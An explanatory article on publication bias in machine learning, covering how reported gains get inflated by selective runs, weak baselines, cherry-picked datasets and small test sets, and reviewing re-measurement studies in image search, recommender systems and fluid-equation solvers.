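# Publication bias and how to infer a lack of progress in machine learning from the literature

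## What is publication bias, and how does it arise in machine learning?

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers, reviewers and editors to publish a study or not depending on its result. For example, researchers publish a drug trial that finds an effect but not an equally careful one that finds none. Unpublished studies are called the "file drawer", after a 1979 article by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal. Readers who see only the published studies get a biased sample, in which effects look larger and more reliable than they are.

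Machine learning programs get better at a task by learning from data. A large share of machine learning papers propose a new method, and most of those report that it beat older ones. Anyone judging whether the field has made progress on a particular problem has to rely mainly on these papers. If they rarely include failed attempts, a long run of reported wins is consistent with either fast progress or almost none.

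### Evidence from fields with a fuller count

Publication bias is hard to measure because unpublished studies are hard to find. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) addressed this by using the archive of Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers compete for places, reviewers vet the designs, and the samples must be large enough to detect the effect being studied. The archive lists every experiment, whether or not it was published. Franco and her co-authors searched for papers based on the experiments from 2002 to 2012, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they found no paper. This gave them 221 experiments whose results and publication status they knew. They called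 a result "strong" if the tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, and "null" if the tests supported few or none.

| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |

Experiments with null results made up 22% of those run but 9% of those published. Most of this drop happened before any editor was involved. Among the experiments that were written up, 10 of the 17 with null results were published, compared with 56 of the 87 with strong results, which is not a significant difference. This doesn't rule out bias among editors, since researchers may have written up only the null results they thought an editor would accept. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they hadn't written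 up their null results, 15 believed that such results had no chance of publication and nine had moved on to other projects. The remaining two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller convenience samples.

Registered reports provide the other useful comparison. A journal accepts a registered report based on its research plan, before the researchers collect any data, and commits to publishing the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported that hypothesis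 in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Some of that gap may have other causes. Authors choose the format themselves, and those who have a risky hypothesis or suspect that a famous effect isn't real have more reason to choose it. Scheel and colleagues therefore say only that it is plausible that registered reports suffer less from publication bias, from the false positives that flexible analysis produces, or from both. Two years later, in the doctoral thesis *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O’Mahony (2023) still saw relatively little evidence on whether the format reduces bias as intended, and set out to build a detailed database of registered reports and closely matched ordinary papers.

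### How a machine learning paper comes about

Suppose a group has a new method for training a program on the task of recognising what is in a photograph. To show that the method works, the group needs a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. It might use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and score the program by the percentage of unseen pictures it labels correctly. The group also needs a baseline, an older or simpler method to compare with the new one.

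The researchers then tune the learning program. They try many combinations of settings, such as how many layers it has, how long it trains, and how far it adjusts itself after each mistake, and keep the combination that scores best. The score also depends on chance, because training begins from random values and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes those random choices. A different seed gives a somewhat different score, so careful groups train with several seeds and report the average and the spread. The results go into a table, typically with a row for each method, a column for each benchmark, and the best figure in bold.

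The people who propose the new method also run this procedure. They choose the benchmark and the baseline, and they decide how much effort to spend on tuning each side. If their method loses, they can often change one thing and run the program again the next day, whereas a social scientist whose survey finds nothing has a finished study and no money for another. If the ninth version wins, the paper is about that version. The first eight never become studies that anyone could count, but they inflate the published gain by an amount that depends on how many there were.

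Researchers usually submit the finished paper to a conference, because conferences are the main place to publish in machine learning, as journals are in most other fields. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Reviewers, who don't know the authors' names, score each paper out of four for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and out of six overall. An area chair, a senior reviewer responsible for a batch of papers, then recommends a decision.

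None of those four headings requires a new method to outperform existing ones. In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that outperforming them has come to count anyway, because significance and originality are hard to judge and a higher score is easy to see. They don't measure this effect, and they acknowledge that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for lack of competitive results. But the conference's organisers seem to share their concern, since the *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) reminds area chairs that new approaches can't at first match the best existing results, and asks them to correct for reviewers' biases against unfashionable subjects.

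A rejected paper can still reach readers, since its authors may already have posted it online and can submit it to another conference. But NeurIPS makes rejected papers public only if their authors ask within two weeks of the decision, so the conference's own archive leaves out the rest.

### Why failed methods are hard to publish

Karl and colleagues call a result positive if it overturns the null hypothesis, the default assumption that an experiment tests, and negative if it does not. In machine learning, the null hypothesis is usually that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A negative result therefore means only that the experiment didn't demonstrate an advantage, and the method may still have one.

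The definition covers two different cases. In the first, an established method turns out to work less well than people believed. Such findings interest people who use the method, and some have become famous. In 1994, Bengio and colleagues analysed why recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, fail to learn connections between distant steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed their long short-term memory network of 1997 to fix this problem. In the second case, a new method fails to beat the old ones. This result has no existing users to interest, and Karl and colleagues judge that papers of this kind appear less often.

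Reviewers also have a good reason to hesitate over negative results, because the idea may be sound even if the attempt failed. The group may have tuned the method badly, tested it on the wrong kind of problem, or left a bug in the code. A positive result shows that at least one combination of settings works, while a negative result shows only that the method failed with the settings the group tried. Someone with more patience or more computers might still get it to work.

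Karl and colleagues reply that the same doubts apply to positive results, since a small gain may come from one lucky setting or a convenient choice of data. Their argument applies more widely than they claim. One successful run is enough to support the claim that a new method works, but papers usually also claim that it beats a baseline. This implies that the baseline can do no better than its reported score. If bad tuning is a reason to distrust a reported failure, it is also a reason to distrust the baseline scores in nearly every results table. Reviewers who accept those scores but object to reported failures are applying the doubt unevenly.

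### Where negative results can go

In medicine, researchers list clinical trials in public registries before the trials begin, so even a trial that never reaches a journal leaves a record. Machine learning has no general registry of this kind for its experiments. A NeurIPS workshop tried to introduce preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they run the experiment, but Karl and colleagues report that the practice has not caught on. They attribute this partly to how fast the field moves and to researchers needing the freedom to change course to keep up. Nobody can therefore repeat Franco's exercise for machine learning as a whole, and attempts to count its unpublished work have to be indirect.

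The field has instead had a few special venues for negative results. NeurIPS has hosted a workshop called *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!* for unexpected negative results, and researchers in language processing have run a similar one. An online journal for negative results had seen little recent activity when Karl and colleagues wrote, and a 2011 special issue of another journal was not followed by another. Workshops help, but they carry less prestige than the main programme, and prestige is much of a researcher's reward for writing up a failure.

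In *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026*, NeurIPS (2026) opened its main programme to papers submitted under the label "Negative Results". The conference's reviewing guidelines for 2026 exclude papers that only report that an experiment did not turn out as hoped. Authors must explain the failure through deeper analysis, and the result must contradict a popular belief and change how people approach an important question. The guidelines give the example of a proof that a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a straight line, cannot follow a curved boundary. Such a proof would be rigorous and important, but it would not qualify because it would surprise nobody.

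The two papers that NeurIPS gave as examples of the category show how high the standard is. One proves that several reasonable standards of fairness in risk scores cannot all hold at once. The other, by Zhang and colleagues in 2016, showed that the classical explanations of why trained models work on new data do not account for neural networks. Neither reports a promising method that only matched its baseline, which must be by far the most common kind of failure. Because negative results have to be surprising to be accepted, those that are accepted will be an unrepresentative sample of those that exist.

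Machine learning conferences have also been only partly receptive to refutations of published papers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that conferences accept, and sometimes showcase, work that is misleading or wrong, and have no robust process for correcting it afterwards. At its 2025 meeting, NeurIPS included the proposal in a panel called *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*. For 2026, NeurIPS lists a call for reproducibility alongside its call for papers. Researchers can also submit papers that mainly test existing systems to the conference's track for evaluations and datasets, where NeurIPS places a recent study with negative findings about AI in health care.

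### Three senses of progress

"Progress" in machine learning can mean a higher benchmark score, a better method under equal conditions, or a problem closer to being solved. Papers report higher scores, which readers tend to interpret as one of the other two kinds of progress.

A method can score higher without being better. Karl and colleagues report that Varoquaux and Cheplygina found several prediction contests on the website Kaggle in which the winners' gains were smaller than the noise in the evaluation. The scores in those contests were therefore not evidence that the winning methods were the best. More tuning or more computing power can also raise the score of a method that would show no advantage if its rivals had as much of both.

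Papers can also report high scores without bringing the problem closer to being solved. Karl and colleagues cite a review by Roberts and colleagues (2021) of programs meant to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. The reviewers identified 2,212 relevant studies, examined the 62 that passed their quality screening, and found that none of the programs was fit for clinical use.

A company that trains an old design on far more data may come much closer to solving a problem without having found a better method. A new method may also reach the same score as the old one at a tenth of the cost, a real improvement that a table of scores would not show.

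Non-progress means that, over a stated period, no advance on a stated problem holds up when old and new methods are compared on the same test, with the same scoring rule and equally careful tuning. A field can publish hundreds of papers with rising scores and still make no progress, if the gains disappear once the older methods are tested and tuned the same way. A single advance that holds up refutes a claim of non-progress, and the claim covers only the stated period, not the years after it. A claim such as "computer vision has stalled" can't be confirmed or refuted from the literature, because it specifies no problem or dates.

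## Why do published improvements look larger than they are?

The gain in a results table is the difference between the measured scores of the new method and the baseline. Part of that difference may come from the method, and the rest comes from luck in the training runs, the particular test problems, and any help that only one side got. These errors mostly raise reported gains rather than cancelling out across the literature, because researchers choose which runs, settings and test problems to report, and then researchers and reviewers choose which papers appear.

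### Keeping the best of many tries

Suppose a baseline scores 70 on average, and a group tries ten variants of a new method, each of which also averages 70. Scores vary randomly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The group runs each variant once and reports only the highest score. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The group will therefore report an average gain of about 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.77 points, even though the new method is no better than the baseline.

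Much of this inflation comes from the first few runs. The best of two runs is too high by 0.28 points on average, the best of five by 0.58, and the best of twenty by 0.93. These figures assume independent runs. Variants tested on the same problems have partly correlated random errors, so the true inflation is somewhat lower.

One real example is Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into a score for each language model, allowing for the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed that companies could test several versions of a model privately on the site and publish only the score of the version they released. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from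 Google between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images, bringing its total to 43.

Many of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, a company with its own models in the ranking. The team couldn't see the scores of those private versions, so they estimated the benefit in other ways. In a simulation, testing 20 versions and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. They also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

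LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. In its own simulation, the bias came to about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. An accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes two possibilities when a company keeps its best-scoring version. The version may really be better, which is what a benchmark is meant to detect, or it may have been lucky.

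For the best of 20 versions to gain the simulated 50 points, the scores must vary with a standard deviation of about 27 points. The margins on the two identical copies were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11 from luck alone if they were the usual 95% intervals. Luck of that size would add about 20 points, so most of the simulated gain would have to come from real differences between versions. The comparison would still be unfair, because a company that enters the best of 27 versions against a rival's only version may have the better product without having the better method.

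Luck doesn't carry over to new data, so the remedy is to test the winner again. LMArena adopted a form of this in May 2025. If a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, the site marks the score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 votes after its release.

The same problem arises when programs automatically search for the instructions that get the best score from a language model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the winning instructions' score on the questions that helped to select them from the score the whole search procedure would get on new questions. Its method repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two, using one part to weigh the candidates and the other to score the result. In tests with eleven open-weight models, the winner's own score could overstate performance enough to change the conclusion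 about whether the search was worth doing.

### Publishing only the large differences

Published gains can be too large even if every group tries one method once and reports the result exactly. Suppose the true gains of new methods follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Half of the methods are then worse than the baseline, and only about 2% beat it by more than 0.6 points. Suppose also that noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A reader sees a reported gain of 1.0 points and wants to know how much of it is real.

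Each measured gain is the true gain plus noise. The two are independent, so their variances add up: 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. To predict the true gain from the measured one, the reader multiplies the measured gain by the covariance of the two, divided by the variance of the measured gain. The covariance is 0.09, because the noise has nothing to do with the true gain. This gives

expected true gain = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25) × 1.0 ≈ 0.26 points.

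The fraction, about 0.26, is called the shrinkage factor. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) gives the expected true effect as τ²b / (se² + τ²), where b is the measured effect, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and se is the standard deviation of the noise. The true gain still varies around its expected value, here with a standard deviation of 0.26, so there is about a 15% chance that the method is no better than the baseline.

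The factor applies to any measured gain of 1.0, published or not. Selective publication removes the results that would have balanced such gains. Over all these studies, the measured and true gains both average zero. If groups published only gains above 1.0, about 4% of the studies would appear, and they would report an average gain of 1.24 points, while their true gains would average 0.33.

The estimate depends heavily on how much true gains vary, which nobody knows. If their standard deviation were 1.0 instead of 0.3, the factor would be 0.8, and a reader who had assumed small gains would wrongly dismiss most of a real advance. The mean of zero is also an assumption. Researchers don't choose ideas at random, and if their ideas usually help a little, the estimate should shrink towards that small gain rather than zero.

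In medicine, the missing results leave a visible gap in the published data. Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from papers in the Medline database, dividing each effect by its standard error. Strikingly few values fell between −2 and 2, roughly the range that counts as not significant.

The evidence in machine learning is weaker. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) collected 117 human-rated comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language processing. If only large differences get published, small studies should report bigger gains than large ones, because a small study needs more luck to be published. The paper found a slight tendency in that direction, too weak to distinguish from chance.

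### Tuning the new method more than the baseline

Researchers may tune a new method harder than the baseline simply because, unlike the baseline, it doesn't work yet. They often take the baseline's settings, or even its score, from an earlier paper.

LoRA is a popular way to adapt a large language model to a task by training a small set of added numbers while leaving the original model unchanged. Many papers have proposed improvements to it. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked whether 64 of these papers tuned three important settings: the number of examples per training step, the size of the added set, and the learning rate, which controls how much the added numbers change at each step. Only one paper tuned all three, and 46 used a single fixed learning rate.

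Comparing methods at a shared learning rate is unfair when they need different ones. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a variant called PiSSA did best at about a tenth of the rate that suited plain LoRA. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant called LoRA-GA solved 64.06% of a set of school mathematics problems at the lowest of eight learning rates, while plain LoRA solved 52.82%. LoRA-GA begins training with adjustment signals about 100 times larger, so it learns at rates too low for plain LoRA. At its own best rate, plain LoRA scored higher than most of the variants, so the 11-point gain at the lowest rate, though correctly measured, is a poor reason to switch methods. When Lee and colleagues tuned plain LoRA and nine variants, all ten finished within 1–2% of one another. Later studies that reran other published methods under the same conditions have found the same pattern.

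A baseline can also score too low because researchers measured it badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve reasoning in language models. Most of the papers reported a score for the model before training that was well below the one in its developer's own release or in a standardised evaluation. Possible causes included answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read, unsuitable settings for generating text, and limits that cut answers short. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model had when the original was measured properly. Some of the original models' higher scores came from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models weren't always given. Chandak and colleagues concede that this isn't fully fair, but argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning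 should still beat what a few examples in the prompt achieve without training.

Equal tuning also removes the advantage a method gains by chance when a group keeps only its best result. In the earlier example, a useless method gained 0.77 points because the group tried ten variants and kept the best. If the group also keeps the best of ten baseline runs, the baseline's expected score rises by 0.77 points too. Both scores are still too high, but the comparison is fair because the expected difference between them is zero.

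### Choosing the test after seeing the results

A method that is exactly as good as its baseline will outperform the baseline on about half of any large collection of datasets. If a group tests the method on forty datasets and reports only the twenty where it scored higher, the results table will show it beating the baseline on every dataset.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a widely used collection of datasets for classifying measurements taken over time, deliberately demonstrates how selecting datasets can make a method look better than it is. The paper takes an idea it calls vacuous and shows it beating a standard baseline on all twenty datasets selected from the collection. It also quotes published papers that used only part of the archive, such as 22 datasets, without explaining the choice. It doesn't accuse anyone of bias, since a group might choose its datasets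 arbitrarily before running any experiments, but it argues that an outsider has essentially no way to tell an innocent selection from a biased one.

Cherry-picking datasets is easiest when a study uses only a few. According to *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), most forecasting studies report results on about four datasets. By choosing which four to report, an author could present 46% of the methods tested as the best and 77% as among the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%. These figures show what an author could do by choosing datasets deliberately, but they don't measure how often this happens.

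Using several scoring rules gives a group more comparisons to choose from. With five datasets and four scoring rules, it has 20. If each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a significant gain where none exists, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Comparisons on the same data are usually correlated, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

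Improvements can look larger than they are even when no one would call any of the evaluation choices wrong. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) kept a set of forecasting methods fixed and changed one evaluation decision at a time, and this was enough to change which method was reported as the winner. In an earlier comparison of methods for detecting attacks on power systems, each of eight such decisions reversed or shifted a result.

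### Test sets too small for the gain

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Card and colleagues illustrate it with two chat programs, A and B, where 65% of all people prefer B. A survey of 100 people will find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 will find one only about 30% of the time. For the smaller survey's result to be significant, at least 18 of the 25 people must choose B, which is 72% rather than the true 65%. A small test therefore misses most real improvements and overstates the ones it finds.

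Card and colleagues applied this idea to GLUE, a group of language tests on which many papers of the time claimed records. For each test they estimated the smallest gain over the best existing model that a new one could show with 80% power. They compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a record. Some of their results, in percentage points, were:

| Test | Test problems | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
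|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (whether a film review is favourable) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QQP (whether two questions are duplicates) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The average improvement claimed on SST-2 amounts to about ten more correct sentences out of 1,821. Typical gains on the larger tests were big enough to detect. Most of the papers reported no significance test, and Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of the improvements came from comparisons with adequate statistical power. In machine translation, a typical test of 2,000 sentences had about a 75% chance of detecting a gain of one point on BLEU, the usual automatic score.

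GLUE has since become too easy for models, and language models now often do the scoring. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured how small a difference such scoring can detect. Nine language models scored answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each. The questions came from three public benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and from a set that Anand built. With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of questions, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Anand also converted 60 improvements claimed in published papers to the same scale, and their median was 0.28 points, which is below the bottom of that range.

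More questions help less than one might expect. Leaving out constants, the error in a system's score has a variance of

V₁/q + V₂/j + V₃/(q × j),

where q is the number of questions and j the number of judges. V₁ reflects questions that happen to suit one system, V₂ reflects judges that happen to favour one, and V₃ covers everything else. With a single judge, V₂ stays at full size however many questions the researchers add. On MT-Bench, going from 30 questions to the usual 80 lowered the smallest detectable difference only from 0.63 to 0.54.

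MT-Bench also allows the fairest comparison, because 17 of the 60 claims used it. Their median gain was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below 0.54, the point at which a measured difference becomes significant. This threshold is more lenient than Card's, because a true gain of exactly 0.54 would reach significance only about half the time.

Between 60% and 73% of the 60 gains fall below the thresholds for the public benchmarks, but Anand treats this range as an upper limit because most of the gains come from tests whose error he did not measure. His panel also included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, which added disagreement, and his general marking instructions separated systems less well than MT-Bench's own. Using MT-Bench's instructions on matched material lowered the smallest detectable gain only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56.

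V₂ counts as error only if a paper claims that judges in general would rate its system higher. A paper that claims only a higher MT-Bench score from one named judge doesn't have to allow for V₂, but then it isn't claiming that its method is better.

Judges agree much more closely when they choose the better of two answers than when they score each one separately. Even with these comparisons, 37 of 53 published gains in win rate were too small to detect with one judge. The median gain was 7.0 percentage points, while the smallest detectable difference was about 10 points on benchmarks of 500 to 805 questions. A system also won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, a bias larger than the median gain, and only about 16% of the papers Anand audited reported controlling for order.

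The small gains may still be real. A real improvement of 0.2 points would look the same in these tests as no improvement, so a single such result is weak evidence for either.

### Crediting the wrong part

Sometimes the gain is real, but the new idea didn't cause it. Suppose a paper introduces a new kind of layer, a new training objective and a longer training run, and reports a total gain of 2.0 points. The researchers can run an ablation, which means retraining the system with one change removed at a time. If removing the longer training lowers the score by 1.9 points and removing the layer barely changes it, other groups should train for longer and ignore the layer. Without the ablation, the paper is named after the layer, and other groups copy the layer.

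In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described a common failing in which researchers emphasise complicated models when the improvement came from tuning, different data preparation or a better statement of the problem. They suggested that researchers may do this to satisfy reviewers, who value technical novelty. Their main example was a study by Melis and colleagues of long short-term memory networks, a 1997 design for reading sequences. A series of papers had attributed their improvements to elaborate new architectures, but the gains came from better tuning. When the models were compared on equal terms, the almost unchanged 1997 design performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt thought that the field might have learned more from the details of the tuning.

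They acknowledged that ablations have limits. Computing costs can make them impractical, and researchers can understand a method in other ways, such as by studying its errors. Removing one part at a time can also mislead when two parts do the same job, because removing either one alone appears not to hurt performance.

Lipton and Steinhardt noticed that task names can exaggerate progress in a similar way. "Reading comprehension" once referred to a grand challenge for artificial intelligence, but by 2018 it also meant predicting the right answers on particular datasets. A paper could therefore report a real gain in "reading comprehension" without making progress on the original challenge.

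### Which remedies address which error

Most of this exaggeration can occur without dishonesty. Selective publication can exaggerate a field's gains even when every paper is accurate, and a small test set misleads researchers as much as their readers. Groups that keep the best of many runs, or tune their own method more than the baselines, may be doing normal development without counting their attempts. Authors who credit a gain to the wrong part of their method often believe their explanation. Lipton and Steinhardt say they fell into the habits they criticise, and they took examples from their own papers. Choosing datasets after seeing the results is the easiest of these practices to use deliberately, but it can also happen without intent to mislead. Readers can therefore discount a reported gain without suspecting its authors of dishonesty.

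The standard remedies each deal with only some of the errors:

| Source of exaggeration | Several seeds | Equal tuning budgets | Error bars | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best of many tries | Reduce it | Cancel it in the comparison | Little help around the winning score | Testing the winner on fresh data |
| Publishing only large gains | Reduce it | No help | Show how much to discount | Publishing whatever the result |
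| Tuning the baseline less | No help | Largely remove it | No help | Checking the baseline against its official score |
| Choosing tests afterwards | No help | No help | No help | Fixing the tests in advance, or reporting all of them |
| Small test sets | Little help | No help | Reveal it | More test problems, or more judges |
| Crediting the wrong part | Little help | Help if the cause was tuning | No help | Ablations |

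Running each method with several seeds averages out luck in training. If the group with ten useless variants ran each one with five seeds, the noise in each average would fall from 0.5 points to 0.5/√5, or 0.22, and the expected false gain would fall from 0.77 to 0.34. In the selective publication example, averaging both methods over five seeds would raise the shrinkage factor from 0.26 to 0.64, if all the noise came from training. Extra seeds don't correct for a test set that happens to favour one method. If every run uses the same bad learning rate, extra seeds make the result more precise, but the comparison is still unfair.

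Error bars understate uncertainty when they leave out a source of noise. Researchers who score with a language model usually calculate error bars by resampling the questions, which ignores disagreement between judges. Anand found that this made the intervals too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. Even correctly calculated intervals are misleading when readers see only successful results. Van Zwet and Cator proved that if a study has less than about a 50% chance of detecting the true effect, and readers see it only when it succeeds, its 95% interval contains the true value less than 95% of the time.

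Readers often can't tell which of these precautions a group took. Anand's audit included 227 papers that used a language model as judge to compare systems. About 46% of them reported a measure of uncertainty, and about 20% reported whether the evaluation was run more than once.

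## How much reported progress survives when the methods are compared again?

The direct way to check a reported gain is to rerun the old and new methods under the same conditions. A study that does this for several published methods is a re-measurement. Between 2019 and 2026, researchers did this, or something close to it, for image search, recommendation, fluid simulation, graph data and language models. The graph data study and one of the language model studies only compared published scores.

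### Image search and recommendation

The two oldest studies cover methods published before 2020, so they are history and don't describe either field today.

In metric learning, a program learns to place pictures in a space so that pictures of the same thing lie close together. An online shop can then find products that look like a customer's photograph by searching for the nearest points. Many papers in the field propose a new loss function, the formula that penalises the program for bad placements during training.

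Two loss functions from 2006 serve as the usual baselines. The contrastive loss takes two pictures at a time and penalises the program if a matching pair lies too far apart or a mismatched pair lies too close together. The triplet loss takes three pictures, an anchor a, a match p and a mismatch n, and the penalty is

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

where d is the distance between two pictures and m is a margin. The penalty disappears once the mismatch is further from the anchor than the match is, by at least m. Many later papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss.

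*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that these papers had changed much more than the loss function. A widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50, while its competitors had used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, a bird photograph's nearest neighbour in a standard collection showed the same species 48.7% of the time with ResNet50 and 41.1% with GoogleNet. Some papers also cropped their training pictures in more varied ways than they described, which improves accuracy. Most set aside no separate data for tuning and reported the best accuracy reached on the test pictures during training.

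Some of the low scores for the two baselines seem to come from one 2016 paper. Its code used a tiny fraction of the pairs and triplets available in each batch of pictures, and it set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers cited the low scores instead of running the baselines again.

Musgrave and colleagues reran the two old loss functions and twelve newer methods with the same network and the same cropping. They gave each method 50 rounds of automatic tuning on part of the training data, then trained it ten times with the best settings. For some of the fourteen, the percentage of test pictures whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class was:

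| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

When they plotted accuracy against year, the trend was roughly flat. They concluded that the newer methods were only marginally better than the old ones, and sometimes no better. Their full results show slightly more progress than that. On birds, the contrastive loss had the highest average of all fourteen methods. But on both cars and products, seven of the twelve newer methods beat it by 1.4 to 3.7 points, with 95% intervals that don't overlap. Thirteen years of work had produced a real improvement on two of the three collections, though far less than a doubling. Two of those seven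 methods, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition research, and metric learning papers had consistently left them out of their comparisons.

Recommender systems choose which films, songs or products to show each user. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed a neural network for this task. Using the original code and data, they could reproduce the results of seven. They then compared those seven networks with several simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a user already liked, and tried 35 settings for each simple method. Six of the seven networks didn't consistently beat the simple methods.

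In one test, researchers hid an item from a user's history, and each program picked five items that might be the hidden one. On the Epinions dataset, one of the networks included the hidden item in its five picks 42% of the time. A list of the most popular items, the same for every user, included it 54% of the time.

Another network, SpectralCF, beat every simple method by a wide margin on a set of film ratings, but only with the training and test split its authors supplied. The popularity of films in that test set looked very different from what a random split would produce. On new random splits, SpectralCF did no better than the list of popular films. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues asked SpectralCF's authors about this but received no explanation.

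Their results also show that a line of research can improve at every step and still be behind an older method. Researchers who compare their network only with other networks would miss this. One network consistently beat its 2015 predecessor. On a collection of scientific articles, its first 50 suggestions included 7.7% of the items it should have found, compared with 5.4% for the predecessor. A nearest-neighbour method that also used the articles' contents found 18.4%.

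The one exception was Mult-VAE, which beat the simple methods by 10–20%. But its lead over a well-tuned linear model from 2011 was at most 5% and disappeared under some scoring rules. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

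### Fluid equations

Engineers describe the flow of air or water with partial differential equations, which relate a quantity such as pressure to its rates of change in space and time. Standard solvers approximate the solution on a grid, and a finer grid is more accurate but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to solve the equations faster.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every paper that both used machine learning to solve such equations and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They left out one popular family of methods that they already knew was slow. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard solver.

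They checked those 76 claims against two rules. First, the two methods must be equally accurate or take equally long. Otherwise, a solver could appear many times faster on a coarse grid than the same solver on a fine grid. Second, the standard solver must be efficient for the problem. Sixty of the papers (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 passed. Those that passed tended to report smaller gains.

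McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, using a better standard solver. The better solver beat the neural network in seven. The most cited paper had reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times, which fell to 7 times. The method in the second most cited paper went from 24 times faster than the baseline to 10 times slower. The method in the fourth most cited went from 80 times faster to slightly slower, and Dresdner and colleagues got the same result for that method on different hardware.

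The study also looked for reporting bias, the tendency to omit or play down unfavourable results. In a random sample of papers on machine learning for these equations, 232 abstracts mentioned a good or bad experimental result. About 95% of these mentioned only good results, 5% mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones.

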